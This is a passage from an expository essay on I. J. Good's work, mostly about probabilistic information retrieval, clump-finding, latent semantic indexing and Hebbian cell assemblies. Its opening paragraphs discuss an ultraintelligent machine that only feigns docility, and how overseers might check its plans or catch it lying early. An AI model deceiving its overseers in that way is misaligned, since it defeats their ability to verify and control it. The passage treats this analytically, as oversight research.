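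Good says a little about where the machine's docility might come from. In 1959 he wanted designers to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1965 he compared the machine's instruction to a child's, and said it would need a good command of language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. "Docile" comes from the Latin for "to teach" and once meant easily taught. So people could train a weak machine to be helpful, and once it had grown far more capable, it could explain how to keep it helpful.

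This removes the circle, but people still have to find out whether the machine really is docile. Good's own measure of evidence shows why that is difficult. Suppose a docile machine would offer a convincing plan for its own control 99 per cent of the time, and a machine that was only pretending to be docile would do so 90 per cent of the time. A convincing plan then multiplies the odds of docility by only 1.1, a weight of evidence of about 0.4 decibans. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability of docility rises from 50 to about 52 per cent.

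People would do better to check the machine's plans than to trust the machine. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding it, so the machine might supply a design for its successor along with a proof that the successor will obey. The machine's owners would still have to define obedience precisely enough for the proof to guarantee what they want. They could also ask the machine their questions early, while it was still weak enough for them to catch it lying, but Good had warned in 1959 that this period might be very short.

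## Recall as a statistical search

Good believed that simulating human recall would be a big step towards ultraintelligence. Storage didn't worry him, because he reckoned nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and computers could already hold that many. But people can also find the right statement in a moment from a few hints, which Good saw as the "near magic" of human memory. To explain it, he treated remembering as a case of a problem librarians already had, finding a document from a few index terms.

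### Memory as a library

In the libraries Good had in mind, an indexer attaches several index terms to each document, and a customer requests documents by listing a few terms in any order. In the simplest system, a machine sorts punched cards and picks out every document that has the customer's terms. Good preferred weighting the terms, so that a document can match a request more or less well.

A person trying to remember a name uses clues such as a face, a place or a first letter in the same way. Good says that the clues need to be relevant, numerous, vivid, independent and specific enough. If they aren't specific enough, the wrong memory is liable to come up.

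The comparison covers only long-term memory, because repeating something one has just heard is like retrieving a document already in one's hands. Meaning seems to matter little for immediate recall. Good cites an experiment in which people recalled sequences of up to fifty words about as well when the sequences made no sense as when they did, as long as each word was likely to follow the five before it.

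Good also explained why people feel so sure of a name once they recall it. The recovered memory brings back further clues that they could have used but hadn't thought of, and these enormously multiply the odds in its favour. Similarly, a library customer who opens the right book recognises it from details she couldn't have listed at the desk. A wrong memory brings back wrong clues, which can block the right memory for several seconds, or longer if the person panics.

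### Evidence for a parallel search

A serial search examines candidates one after another, while a parallel search examines them all at once. Good imagined a library in which every document had its own electrical circuit, tuned to its index terms. The customer's terms would go out to all the circuits together, as when someone asks a theatre audience whether there is a doctor in the house. A master control would fetch the document whose circuit responded with the most energy. If that document didn't satisfy the customer, the control would disconnect its circuit and try again. Ideally the machine would also report probabilities and stop after, say, ten documents, or once their probabilities totalled more than 95 per cent.

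Good thought it "virtually certain" that human recall also uses a parallel search, mainly because nerves are slow. His comparison of brains with computers implies about 1,000 pulses a second in the brain. Even if one pulse were enough to check a remembered statement, checking ten million of them in turn would take nearly three hours. Good allowed that the search might be partly serial, since less familiar memories take longer to find. But he suggested that the delay might arise because those memories need stronger clues to be recalled.

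Nerves are too slow for the brain to check every memory in turn, but they are fast enough for a serial search that discards half the candidates at each step. Such a search needs only fifteen yes-or-no questions to pick out one word from a vocabulary of 30,000.

Good's other evidence comes from word frequencies. According to Zipf's law, the frequency of the rth commonest word in a language is roughly proportional to 1/r, so the tenth commonest word is about 100 times as frequent as the thousandth. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot explained the law by supposing that a language conveys as much information as it can for a given effort. Under that assumption, frequency falls exponentially with effort:

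$$p_r \propto e^{-cE_r}$$

Here E is the effort of producing the rth most common word and c is a constant. If effort grows as log r, the frequency is proportional to 1/rᶜ, which gives Zipf's law when c is close to 1. If effort is proportional to r, as it would be if the mind searched its words one by one from the most common to the rarest, frequencies fall far too fast. Suppose the twentieth word is half as common as the tenth, as Zipf's law predicts. With effort proportional to r, the thousandth word would then be more than 10²⁹ times rarer than the tenth, so nobody would ever say it.

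Good thought it reasonable that a parallel search would take effort proportional to log r, but he didn't explain why. This is weak evidence for a parallel search, because a serial search by repeated halving also takes logarithmic effort. Zipf's law can also arise without any memory. A monkey hitting typewriter keys at random, including the space bar, would produce "words" that roughly follow it, because there are a few short words, each fairly common, and many long ones, each rare.

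### The retrieval formula

Let P(D) be the probability that a customer wants document D before she gives any index terms, and let W stand for all the terms she then gives. Her terms multiply that probability by some factor, and the logarithm of the factor is the mutual information I(D:W). Taking logarithms gives Good's retrieval formula:

$$\log P(D \mid W) = \log P(D) + I(D:W)$$

The formula is exact, but using it requires a separate value of I for every combination of terms that a customer might give. The terms may instead be independent of one another, both over all searches and among searches for D. The mutual information then splits into one part for each term:

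$$\log P(D \mid W_1 \ldots W_m) = \log P(D) + \sum_r I(D:W_r)$$

Now the library needs only one number for each term-document pair. Good acknowledged that both formulas are just Bayes' theorem rewritten. He liked this form because each part of the sum might correspond to something physical, such as the strength of a bond between two memory traces.

Suppose a library on codebreaking has a log of 100,000 successful searches, and the document is a report on naval Enigma.

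| Terms the reader gave, with or without others | Searches | Searches for the report | Probability of the report | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 1 |
| "Enigma" | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 50 |
| "Cipher" | 5,000 | 40 | 0.008 | 8 |
| "Enigma" and "cipher" | 200 | 20 | 0.1 | 100 |

A reader now gives both terms. The independence formula multiplies 1/1000 by 50 and by 8, which gives a probability of 0.4 that she wants the report. The correct probability, calculated from the log, is 0.1. The formula's answer is four times too high because it counts some of the evidence twice. Readers tend to use the two terms together, so 200 searches include both, rather than the 50 expected if the terms were independent.

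The independence formula can also give probabilities above 1. For example, a third term with a factor of 5 would raise the estimate from 0.4 to 2. Weights of evidence avoid this because they multiply the odds, which have no upper limit. Good mentions using them to choose between two documents.

### When clues overlap

One remedy is to keep the sum but choose its numbers freely:

$$\text{score}(D) = a_D + \sum_r b_{D,r}\,\varepsilon_r$$

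Here ε is 1 if the reader gives term r and 0 if she doesn't. Statisticians call this formula a linear discriminant. The independence formula is the special case in which a is the logarithm of the prior probability and each b is a mutual information. The simplest perceptrons used linear discriminants, and so did programs for chess and draughts. A machine that learns its own values for b can reduce the weights of "Enigma" and "cipher" until their sum is no longer too high, but then each weight is too low when a reader gives only one of the terms. Good cites a claim that freely chosen weights often do much better than the independence formula.

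Another remedy is to correct for each combination of terms. Good's interaction between a document and two terms is the amount by which the separate clues overstate the joint one:

$$I(D,W_1,W_2) = I(D:W_1) + I(D:W_2) - I(D:W_1 \text{ and } W_2)$$

For the Enigma report, this is log 50 + log 8 − log 100, which equals log 4. In base-10 logarithms, the corrected calculation is −3 + 1.70 + 0.90 − 0.60 = −1.00, which gives the correct probability of 0.1.

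With more terms, the corrections form a series:

$$\log P(D \mid W_1 \ldots W_m) = \log P(D) + \sum I(D,W_r) - \sum I(D,W_r,W_s) + \sum I(D,W_r,W_s,W_t) - \ldots$$

The sums run over single terms, then pairs, then triples, and so on. The complete series is exact, but a machine can stop early if some error is acceptable. Stopping after the pairs gives a quadratic discriminant, which assigns weights to pairs of terms as well as to single terms. Good's example is chess, where having both bishops is worth more than the sum of their separate values.

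An interaction can also be negative. "White" and "house" are each weak evidence that a reader wants a book on the American presidency, but together they are strong evidence. If their separate factors were 2 and 3 and their joint factor were 600, the interaction would be log 0.01, or −2. Subtracting it would raise the estimate a hundredfold.

The number of corrections grows very quickly. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains 450 million pairs and about 4.5 trillion triples, and each document needs its own values. Good suggests that people may use only a few terms of the series, which would help explain why their recall and probability judgments are not entirely rational. An ultraintelligent machine might use more by calling on an ordinary computer. The suggestion that people use only a few terms fits awkwardly with Good's conclusions, where he presumes that the brain handles interactions up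 to about the sixth or seventh order and attributes its "magical proficiency" in recall largely to this.

### Events that have never happened

A library would have to estimate all these quantities from past searches, and most of the counts would be zero, because even 100 index terms allow about 10³⁰ combinations. If a librarian takes a count of zero to mean a probability of zero, the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity, and a single word with a zero count rules out a document however strongly the other clues favour it.

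Good had worked on this problem with Turing during the war, and he published their solution, now called Good–Turing estimation, in 1953. Suppose a library records 10,000 searches, each linking one term to one document, and finds that 1,500 of these term–document pairs occurred exactly once. The last search produced a new pair only if its pair is one of those 1,500. Each search is equally likely to have come last, so the chance of this is 1,500 in 10,000. The chance that the next search will produce a new pair is about the same, 15 per cent.

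To make room for the unseen pairs, the librarian must reduce the counts of the others. She treats a pair that occurred r times as though it had occurred

$$r^* = (r+1)\,\frac{n_{r+1}}{n_r}$$

times, where n with subscript r is the number of pairs that occurred r times. A pair that occurred once counts as 2 × 600 / 1,500, or 0.8. The method estimates the total probability of the unseen pairs but doesn't say which of them are likely. Good hoped that sorting words and documents into clumps would help with that.

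A simpler method is to add a small constant to every count before taking logarithms. Good recommended a constant smaller than 1. The choice matters a great deal when there are many unseen pairs. If there are a million, adding 0.5 to each adds half a million imaginary searches and gives the unseen pairs about 98 per cent of the probability. The constant would have to be below 0.002 to match the Good–Turing figure of 15 per cent.

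Good also used the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

and it is higher when the probability is more evenly spread. Of all the sets of probabilities that agree with the known totals, the principle selects the one with the highest entropy. Good puts the idea "in a nutshell" as assuming as much statistical independence as one can. If the codebreaking library knew only that 1,000 searches used "Enigma" and 5,000 used "cipher", the principle would predict that 50 used both. The true figure is 200. Good treated such predictions as provisional hypotheses, so the librarian would replace this one once she had counted the pair.

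In 1963 Good had proved that if one knows the totals for every group of r events, maximum entropy sets all interactions among more than r events to zero. This does not directly justify cutting the retrieval series short, because the theorem concerns a different kind of interaction. Its interactions use the probabilities of complete combinations, including which events did not happen, while those in the retrieval series use only the events that did. Good says that nobody had yet investigated whether a similar justification exists for the kind used in the retrieval series. He also expected the calculation to be prohibitive for a library, though perhaps practicable for recognising printed letters.

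When a reader searches for "Enigma", Good counts her search towards the total for "Enigma" with or without other terms, as the table above does. He calls it very misleading to record a "no" for every term in the vocabulary that she didn't give, because she has not said that submarines, for example, are irrelevant. She would have said so only if the library had given her the whole vocabulary as a list to tick.

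### Probabilistic indexing and ranking

M. E. Maron and his team at the American company Ramo-Wooldridge were working on the same idea. Maron wrote up a probabilistic theory of retrieval in August 1958, according to BCS IRSG's *1959*, a short history from the British Computer Society's information retrieval group. Good wrote a research report on retrieval for IBM the same year. In the 1965 paper, he says that he and Maron's team suggested probabilistic indexing independently, and that Maron's team treated it in more detail.

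Maron, Kuhns and Ray (1959), in *Probabilistic Indexing*, start from "semantic noise", their name for the problem that a term can stand for many subjects and a subject can go under many terms. Because of this, a search for exact matches misses relevant documents and returns irrelevant ones, in no useful order. They compare the indexer to a noisy communication channel. The document is the input, the index terms are the output, and the search works back from the terms to the document the reader most probably wants. This is very close to Good's regeneration. Their indexers gave each term a weight, and a computer combined the weights with statistics on library use to produce a "relevance number" for ranking the documents. Maron and Kuhns (1960), in *On Relevance, Probabilistic Indexing and Information Retrieval*, describe the request as "a clue", the word Good uses for what starts a search of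 memory.

In the 1970s Stephen Robertson and Karen Spärck Jones developed a different version. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, explain that Maron and Kuhns in effect counted users, asking how many of the people who look under a heading would want a particular book, whereas Robertson and Spärck Jones counted documents, asking how many of those that match a word would suit a particular user. Good's log of successful searches counts users, so it requires records of many searches and doesn't help with a document nobody has yet asked for. But web search engines now receive the same query from many people and record what they click on, and Robertson and Zaragoza note that this has strengthened the case for the older approach.

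The document-counting approach led to BM25, one of the most successful formulas for searching text. It adds up a weight for each word of the query that appears in the document:

$$w = \frac{f}{k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L}{\bar{L}}\right)+f} \times \log\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$$

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length, L with a bar is the average length, N is the number of documents, n is the number that contain the word, and k and b are adjustable settings. The logarithm gives more weight to rare words. In a million documents, the base-10 logarithm is about 4 for a word that appears in 100 of them and about 0.95 for one that appears in 100,000. The fraction limits the effect of repetition. With k at 1 and a document of average length, one occurrence gives half the maximum weight, three give three quarters, and ten give 91 per cent.

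Like Good's scheme, BM25 ranks documents by probability, adds logarithms, puts a small constant into its counts, and treats words the user didn't mention as neutral. It also assumes a form of independence, which Robertson and Zaragoza concede is generally false. They say that such models work remarkably well anyway, and that a weaker assumption is enough. Two words may tend to occur together, as long as they do so to the same degree in relevant and irrelevant documents.

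Good expected interactions to matter much more than this. The nearest test has been to use the positions of words, such as by ranking documents higher when the query's words appear close together. Robertson and Zaragoza report only small gains, and suggest this is because users already add a word when their query would otherwise be ambiguous. That counts against Good's view for typed searches, but less so for human memory, because someone struggling to remember a name can't always think of another clue.

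Good's measure for a single pair of events is now called pointwise mutual information, and linguists use it to find words that go together. He cites Robert Fano's 1961 textbook for the definition as well as his own work. The measure is unreliable for rare events. If a term and a document each appear once in 10,000 searches, and in the same search, the estimated factor is 10,000, based on a single search. Good recognized this problem and wanted a different estimate for counts of 0 or 1.

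### Retrieval in 2025 and 2026

Many current search systems use neural networks instead of counting words. The network turns each document and each query into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the system returns the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. This lets a search for "glasses" find a document about spectacles.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that embeddings of a fixed length can't pick out every possible set of documents once the collection is large enough. They also built a simple test from 50,000 short descriptions of what people like. It had 1,000 queries about who likes a certain thing, each with two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20 per cent of the right answers in their first 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect.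 In a smaller test that replaced the things people liked with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent and one embedding model's by 39 per cent. Embeddings match meanings better than BM25 does, but they lose distinctions that its word counts keep.

Some systems therefore combine the two. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) describes hybrids that merge a ranked list from each method, and language models that choose a method for each query. BM25 can also do well alone when a capable language model runs the search. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) paired it with GPT-5.5, which answered 83.1 per cent of the questions correctly on the BrowseComp-Plus test. That beat the released search agents that used embeddings, though the language model may account for much of the result. A model that reads its results can try a synonym next, much as Good's rememberer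 gets new clues from whatever comes to mind.

*A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on searches where neither shared words nor similar meanings are enough, and only a chain of inference connects the query to the document. For example, a programmer might want other problems that can be solved with the same technique as the current one, although their descriptions have nothing else in common. Good's retrieval formula still applies, because it is only Bayes' theorem, but a log of past searches may contain nothing from which to estimate the mutual information, so the system has to infer the connection itself.

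## Sorting words and documents into groups

Good's retrieval formula needs a number for the link between each clue and each possible answer, but most pairs have never turned up together. A 30,000-word vocabulary, for example, has 450 million pairs of words. Good thought it hardly practical for a machine without massive parallelism to keep the numbers for all these pairs ready for use, even if somebody had worked them out. He also thought that no practical sample of language was large enough to work them out by counting.

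If word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the 20,000th most common word in that vocabulary makes up about one word in 218,000. Two unrelated words that rare would appear in the same twenty-word sentence about once in 2.4 billion words of text, which would take eighteen years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

Good held that two words can be associated because both often occur with a third word, or with other words from the same clump, which is a group of words or documents that tend to occur together. For example, people see at once that "ferry" goes with "fare", even if they have never put the two together, because "bus" goes with "fare". Good suggested taking the mutual information between "ferry" and "fare" as equal to that between "bus" and "fare". He regarded this as a use of meaning, which the simplest learning machines of the time lacked. Those machines relied on frequencies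 alone, so they would give a probability of zero to a pair that had not occurred before.

In a conference discussion printed as *Discussion on Paper 25* (1961), Good had outlined one way to use third words. He proposed taking a table of the relevance of each word to each other word, scaling each row to add up to 1, and then adding the table's square and cube to it. Squaring the table adds up the links between two words that pass through a third. If "ferry" has a link of 0.2 to "bus", and "bus" has one of 0.3 to "fare", this adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the link between "ferry" and "fare".

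He also said that the theory of clumps, which he suggested calling "clumpology", was bound to be largely experimental because no theoretical reason favoured one definition of a clump over another. By 1965 Good had settled on the name "botryology", from the Greek for a bunch of grapes. He distinguished it from the study of clusters, whose practitioners mostly grouped points in space by orthodox statistical methods, but he expected the two subjects to merge.

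### The clump-finding algorithm

Good's algorithm sorts terms and documents at the same time. It starts from a table of how often each term occurs in each document. Here is a small one with two transport words and two brain words:

| | Fares guide | Travel guide | Brain paper A | Brain paper B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ferry | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| neuron | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| cortex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 |

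The fares guide never mentions ferries, so this table has its own version of the "ferry" and "fare" problem.

The algorithm adds a small constant to every count to cope with the zeros, then takes logarithms. Good used logarithms because the method adds its entries, and a sum of log-frequencies is a log-likelihood. With a constant of 0.5 and logarithms to base 3, the counts 0, 1, 4 and 13 become −0.63, 0.37, 1.37 and 2.37.

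The next step is "balancing", which means adding one number to each row and one to each column so that every row and column adds up to zero. This stops common words and long documents from dominating. The balanced table, B, is:

| | Fares guide | Travel guide | Brain paper A | Brain paper B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| ferry | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| neuron | −1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
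| cortex | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |

The algorithm now gives each term a sign x and each document a sign y, either +1 or −1, and looks for signs that make this score large:

$$\sum_{i,j} x_i\,B_{ij}\,y_j$$

The score is high when positive entries link terms and documents with the same sign, and negative entries link those with opposite signs. The algorithm holds the terms' signs fixed and chooses the best sign for each document, then holds the documents' signs fixed and chooses the best sign for each term. Neither step can lower the score. The algorithm stops when the score is the same twice in a row.

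Suppose the algorithm starts with "bus" at +1 and the other three terms at −1. Adding up each column with those signs gives 3, 2, −2 and −3, so the two guides get +1 and the two brain papers get −1, for a score of 10. Adding up each row with the documents' signs gives 5 for "bus", 3 for "ferry", −5 for "neuron" and −3 for "cortex", so "ferry" switches to +1 and the score rises to 16. Another round changes nothing, so the algorithm ends with "bus" and "ferry" in one clump with both guides, including the one that never mentions ferries.

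The algorithm can give a poor grouping if it starts from the wrong signs. If "bus" and "neuron" begin at +1 and "ferry" and "cortex" at −1, the signs never change and the score stays at 4. Good knew that the method finds only a local maximum, a score that no single step can improve. He doesn't suggest a remedy, but the obvious one would be to run the algorithm from several starts and keep the highest score.

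The algorithm produces smaller clumps by taking the rows and columns of one clump, balancing them again and splitting them the same way. Repeated splitting produces a tree. Good wanted clumps to overlap in some applications, so he suggested also admitting terms and documents whose totals were only slightly negative. A word like "network", which occurs in writing about both transport and brains, would have a total near zero and could belong to both clumps.

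Good planned to use the clumps to estimate mutual information where a count was 0 or 1, but he admitted that his methods "have not been completely worked out". A simple way would be to pool the counts. The table records 52 occurrences, 12 of them in the guides, and those 12 include every occurrence of a transport word. Knowing that a word is about transport therefore multiplies the probability that it comes from one of the guides by 52/12, or about 4.3. A librarian could use that factor for "ferry" and the fares guide instead of the zero given by the raw count.

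### The Cambridge theory of clumps

Roger Needham and A. F. Parker-Rhodes had already developed the theory of clumps at the Cambridge Language Research Unit, a small group that worked on machine translation and retrieval. Good acknowledged that his algorithm was closest to one of Needham's. Needham's version used a table of how often terms occurred together, without logarithms or balancing, so it grouped one kind of object at a time.

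Needham (1965), in *Applications of the Theory of Clumps*, explains that the unit had arranged its library's index terms in a large network by hand, and that enlarging the network took enormous labour. Needham therefore wanted a machine to find groups of terms that a searcher could substitute for one another.

Needham defined a clump as a set in which each member has more total resemblance to the other members than to everything outside, and each non-member has more to the other non-members than to the members. He rejected the obvious definition, a set in which every pair of terms is closely linked, because a single wrong entry could break up a group. That definition also failed for synonyms, which seldom occur in the same document but do occur with the same other terms. Good makes a very similar point about "ferry" and "bus".

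Needham also marked the two sides of a division with +1 and −1, and moved misplaced objects across until none remained. He got the best results by starting with one object on one side and everything else on the other, as in the example above. He couldn't determine from his program how many clumps there were or whether it had found them all.

Needham had experience with real data, which Good lacked. In a trial with 342 terms from about 400 documents, one clump included "phrase marker", "transformational grammar" and "Markov process". Documents that shared three terms with a request and belonged to all its clumps proved more relevant than documents that shared five terms but didn't belong to all its clumps. The evidence is fairly weak, since Needham's team judged relevance from their own knowledge of the library.

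Good had suggested that his method could classify diseases if symptoms replaced terms and patients replaced documents. Needham describes a tentative trial of this idea with the Cambridge program. The program used data on 32 symptoms in 180 patients with blood diseases, and it reproduced the conventional groupings except for one poorly understood disease. Karen Spärck Jones, who later helped to develop the document-counting approach to retrieval, used the same methods to build a thesaurus. She started with 500 small sets of words that were synonymous in at least one context, and the program grouped sets that shared words. Needham called the results satisfactory but the sample too small.

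### A vector for every term and document

Good briefly describes a second method that doesn't need clumps. Multiplying B by its transpose B′ (the same table with rows and columns swapped) gives a square table, BB′, for comparing every term with every other. B′B does the same for documents. An eigenvector of a square table is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. Each eigenvector of BB′ represents a pattern in how the terms occur. In the example, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the values 0.59 for "bus", 0.40 for "ferry", −0.59 for "neuron" and −0.40 for "cortex", so its signs match the clumps.

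A term's vector consists of its numbers in all these patterns, and a document's vector comes from the matching eigenvectors of B′B. Good defined the relevance of a term to a document as the correlation coefficient between their vectors. He hoped to find by experiment how relevance related to mutual information and then use the result in his retrieval formula. He warned that the amount of calculation would be "exceedingly great", whereas a next-generation computer could perhaps manage the clumping.

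Needham had noticed that clumps must be related to eigenvectors but couldn't say how. For Good's algorithm, the relation is that if x and y could be any vectors of a fixed length, instead of lists of +1s and −1s, the pair with the highest score would be the eigenvectors of BB′ and B′B with the largest eigenvalues.

### Latent semantic indexing

The method closely resembles one that became well known a quarter of a century later. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990), in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, wanted searches to find relevant documents that didn't contain the searcher's words. They used the singular value decomposition, which splits a table X of terms and documents into three parts:

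$$X = T\,S\,D'$$

The columns of T are the eigenvectors of XX′, and those of D are the eigenvectors of X′X. S holds the square roots of the eigenvalues. Both methods therefore take term and document coordinates from the same kinds of eigenvectors, but they differ in other ways.

| | Good | Deerwester and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation of the counts | Logarithms, then balancing | None in the first tests |
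| Numbers in each vector | As many as there are index terms | About 100 |
| Request with several terms | Add the mutual information for each term | Average the terms' vectors and find documents near the result |
| Tests | None | Two collections of abstracts |

The number of dimensions matters most. Deerwester and colleagues kept the strongest patterns and discarded the rest as noise. Good ordered the eigenvectors by strength but kept them all, and gave the weakest the same weight as the strongest. With all of them kept, the vectors for any two terms are at right angles, so "bus" is no closer to "ferry" than to "neuron".

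In the small example, keeping every pattern makes the method rank a paper about brains above a guide to fares as a match for "ferry". The cosine (a close relative of the correlation coefficient) between "ferry" and the fares guide is −0.19, while between "ferry" and brain paper A it is +0.19. If one instead rebuilds the balanced table from its strongest pattern alone, the entry for "ferry" and the fares guide rises from 0 to 0.66, and the entry for "ferry" and brain paper A is −0.66. Good's description also doesn't mention that anyone who calculates the two sets of eigenvectors separately has to make their signs agree, because reversing all the signs in an eigenvector gives an equally valid one.

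Discarding patterns helped in practice. In a collection of 1,033 medical abstracts, Deerwester and colleagues found that average precision, the share of retrieved documents that were relevant, rose from 0.25 with 10 dimensions to 0.52 with 100. In some smaller trials, precision fell again when they kept too many dimensions. Latent semantic indexing scored 0.51 on the medical abstracts, compared with 0.45 for plain word matching, but both scored 0.11 on 1,460 abstracts about information science.

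Their method also gives each word a single point, so a word with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", ends up at an average of those meanings. Overlapping clumps handle such words better, because "bank" can belong to one clump about money and another about rivers.

### Word embeddings and the question of credit

Word embeddings apply the same principle to each word's neighbours. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, which learns a vector of a few hundred numbers for each word by training a small neural network to predict the word's neighbours. "Ferry" and "bus" have similar neighbours, so they get similar vectors. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that one version of word2vec in effect compresses a table of pointwise mutual information, shifted by a constant.

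Good's balanced table is closely related to a table of mutual information. The usual estimate of mutual information is, up to a constant, the logarithm of a count minus the logarithms of its row and column totals. Balancing instead subtracts the average of the logarithms in the row and the average of those in the column. Word2vec differs from Good's method in that it counts neighbouring words rather than occurrences in documents, and its short vectors force it to generalise, while Good's full-length vectors do not.

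Good seems to have received no credit for the eigenvector method. Deerwester and colleagues discuss several forerunners and say that, except for a 1979 proposal by Matthew Koll, earlier methods represented either terms or documents, but not both. Good had proposed vectors for both fourteen years before Koll, but their references include nothing by him, not even his 1969 paper on the mathematics they used, *Some Applications of the Singular Decomposition of a Matrix*. No historian appears to have traced latent semantic indexing or word embeddings back to Good, and the resemblance alone is not evidence of influence.

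Good received some credit for the broader idea of sorting documents automatically. A later textbook on information retrieval names him and the British information scientist Robert Fairthorne among the first to recommend it, but it cites Good's 1958 report for IBM, not the 1965 paper.

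## The brain theory: assemblies and subassemblies of neurons

Good designed his clump-finding algorithm for an ordinary computer, but he thought an artificial neural network might do the same search faster because its parts all work at once. He therefore needed a theory of how a network of neurons could store tens of thousands of words and find the right one from a few clues. He developed one by revising Donald Hebb's 1949 theory. He hoped his version would contribute to psychology even if the first ultraintelligent machine did not use a neural network.

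### Hebb's assembly and Milner's repair

In Hebb's theory, a particular large set of neurons fires when a person thinks of a dog. The neurons excite one another, so the activity keeps circulating, or "reverberating", for a while after the dog has gone. Hebb called such a set a cell assembly, and thought it usually corresponded to a "single element of consciousness". In 1959 Good cited an estimate that a single idea lasts about a quarter of a second. A neuron acts in about a thousandth of a second, so he reckoned that an impulse could go round a closed circuit 100 or 200 times before the idea faded. The zoologist J. Z. Young had suggested that the brain needs this repetition to make any lasting change.

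Assemblies form through learning. When neurons often fire together, the synapses between them strengthen until activity in some of the neurons is enough to set off the rest.

This process has no obvious stopping point. If a child often thinks of the lead just after thinking of the dog, the synapses between the two assemblies strengthen as well. Eventually either one sets off the other, and they become a single assembly. The same then happens with the lead and the park, and so on. Hebb's student Peter Milner pointed out that without inhibition the assemblies would spread until one of them filled the whole cortex.

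Milner (1957), in *The Cell Assembly*, wanted to keep Hebb's psychology and make the underlying neural processes more explicit. Hebb had tried to use only known or highly probable properties of neurons, but these soon proved inadequate. Milner therefore assumed that neurons tend to inhibit their neighbours. Good pictured the resulting assembly as a three-dimensional fishing net stretched through the cortex, with the inhibited neurons as its holes.

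Good accepted the need for inhibition but was uneasy about the idea that every assembly had to be a net filling the cortex, because it was hard to see how one brain could hold enough different ones. He wanted theorems on how many distinct assemblies were possible, and suspected that the thinness of the cortex mattered. Flattened out, the cortex would measure about 50 centimetres by 50 centimetres by 2 millimetres. If the mathematics proved too hard, he suggested experimenting with artificial networks, starting with small ones and working up to one 10,000 by 10,000 neurons across and 50 thick.

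### Good's "Mark III"

Milner had subtitled his paper "Mark II", so Good called his own version "Mark III". It adds a central control. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield had argued that a region deep in the older part of the brain, the centrencephalic system, governs the cortex. Good supposed that this region responds to total cortical activity. When the total is high, it sends more inhibitory pulses to inactive parts of the cortex, and when the total is low, it excites the cortex. Good compared this negative feedback to the control of an atomic reactor, whose chain reaction must neither die out nor run away.

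With a central control, an assembly can have almost any pattern, as long as it isn't too large. This makes it much easier to believe that one brain has room for a vast number of assemblies. The control would also keep assemblies roughly equal in size, and changing its setting could account for degrees of wakefulness. Good found Hebb's theory easier to accept when he combined it with Penfield's, though some people thought the two were inconsistent.

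He also thought consciousness was probably associated with the control region. Since this region is in the old part of the brain, he inferred that lower animals are conscious too and can feel "real metaphysical pain". He added that some experimenters disliked this inference "for obvious reasons".

### From one thought to the next

Between thoughts, no assembly dominates the cortex, but small groups of neurons from earlier assemblies are still active. The control region responds to the low total activity by exciting the cortex, which makes these groups more active. When activity reaches a critical level, the active neurons and the control region begin to inhibit most of the other neurons. Good defines this as the moment when an assembly starts to fire. For about half a second, that assembly dominates the cortex and no other can be very active.

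The assembly then tires and breaks up. Good's main addition to Hebb's theory is that the more densely connected parts of an assembly, its subassemblies, go on reverberating after the whole has stopped, typically for about ten seconds but sometimes for several minutes. Good argued that the densest parts don't tire first, as might be expected, because their synapses also tend to be stronger.

The next assembly to fire depends on current sensory input, the assembly that was just active, and all the subassemblies that remain from earlier ones. After a listener hears "the farmer's dog rounded up the", the subassemblies left from "farmer", "dog" and "rounded up" all help to set off the assembly for "sheep". A ten-second sentence would take about twenty assemblies. Once an assembly is well established, a small fraction of its subassemblies can set it off, and Good suggests that this is why practised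 readers needn't look at all the print. If the active groups form a new combination, the synapses between them strengthen and the combination becomes a lasting assembly, which means the person has learned something or had a new idea.

When an assembly fires, it physically regenerates a standard pattern from incomplete clues. Good says this regeneration can only be approximate, because exact regeneration would rule out learning. An assembly can also be more or less active, and its subassemblies carry that difference forward. A half-recognised word would leave weaker traces, so later words could still change how the listener interprets it.

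Milner explained short-term traces differently. When an assembly stops, many of its neurons have received some input but not enough to fire, and for a few seconds these "primed" neurons fire more easily. Good conceded that priming might explain everything without subassemblies. He preferred subassemblies because they are discrete units, which suited his idea of regeneration with probabilities, but he thought the brain might well use both.

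The psychologist F. H. Allport objected in 1955 that, under Hebb's theory, people should be able to see a whole and its parts equally vividly at the same time, which they can't. If the assembly for a triangle grows out of the assemblies for its three corners, all four ought to be active together. Good replied that the triangle's assembly contains only pieces of the corners' assemblies, along with neurons that belong to none of them, so it can fire without the corners' assemblies firing. This reply is incomplete, because Good also believed that a small part of a well-formed assembly can set off the rest. The pieces in the triangle's assembly should therefore set off the corners' assemblies. His stronger answer is that a firing assembly inhibits the others, preventing any of them from becoming very active for half a second.

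### Reciting pi

Good illustrates the theory with people who can recite several hundred digits of pi, such as the mathematician A. C. Aitken and the songwriter Tom Lehrer. Suppose Aitken has one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9. The digit he has just said doesn't determine the next one, because in 3.14159265358 a 9 follows the first 5, a 3 follows the second and an 8 follows the third.

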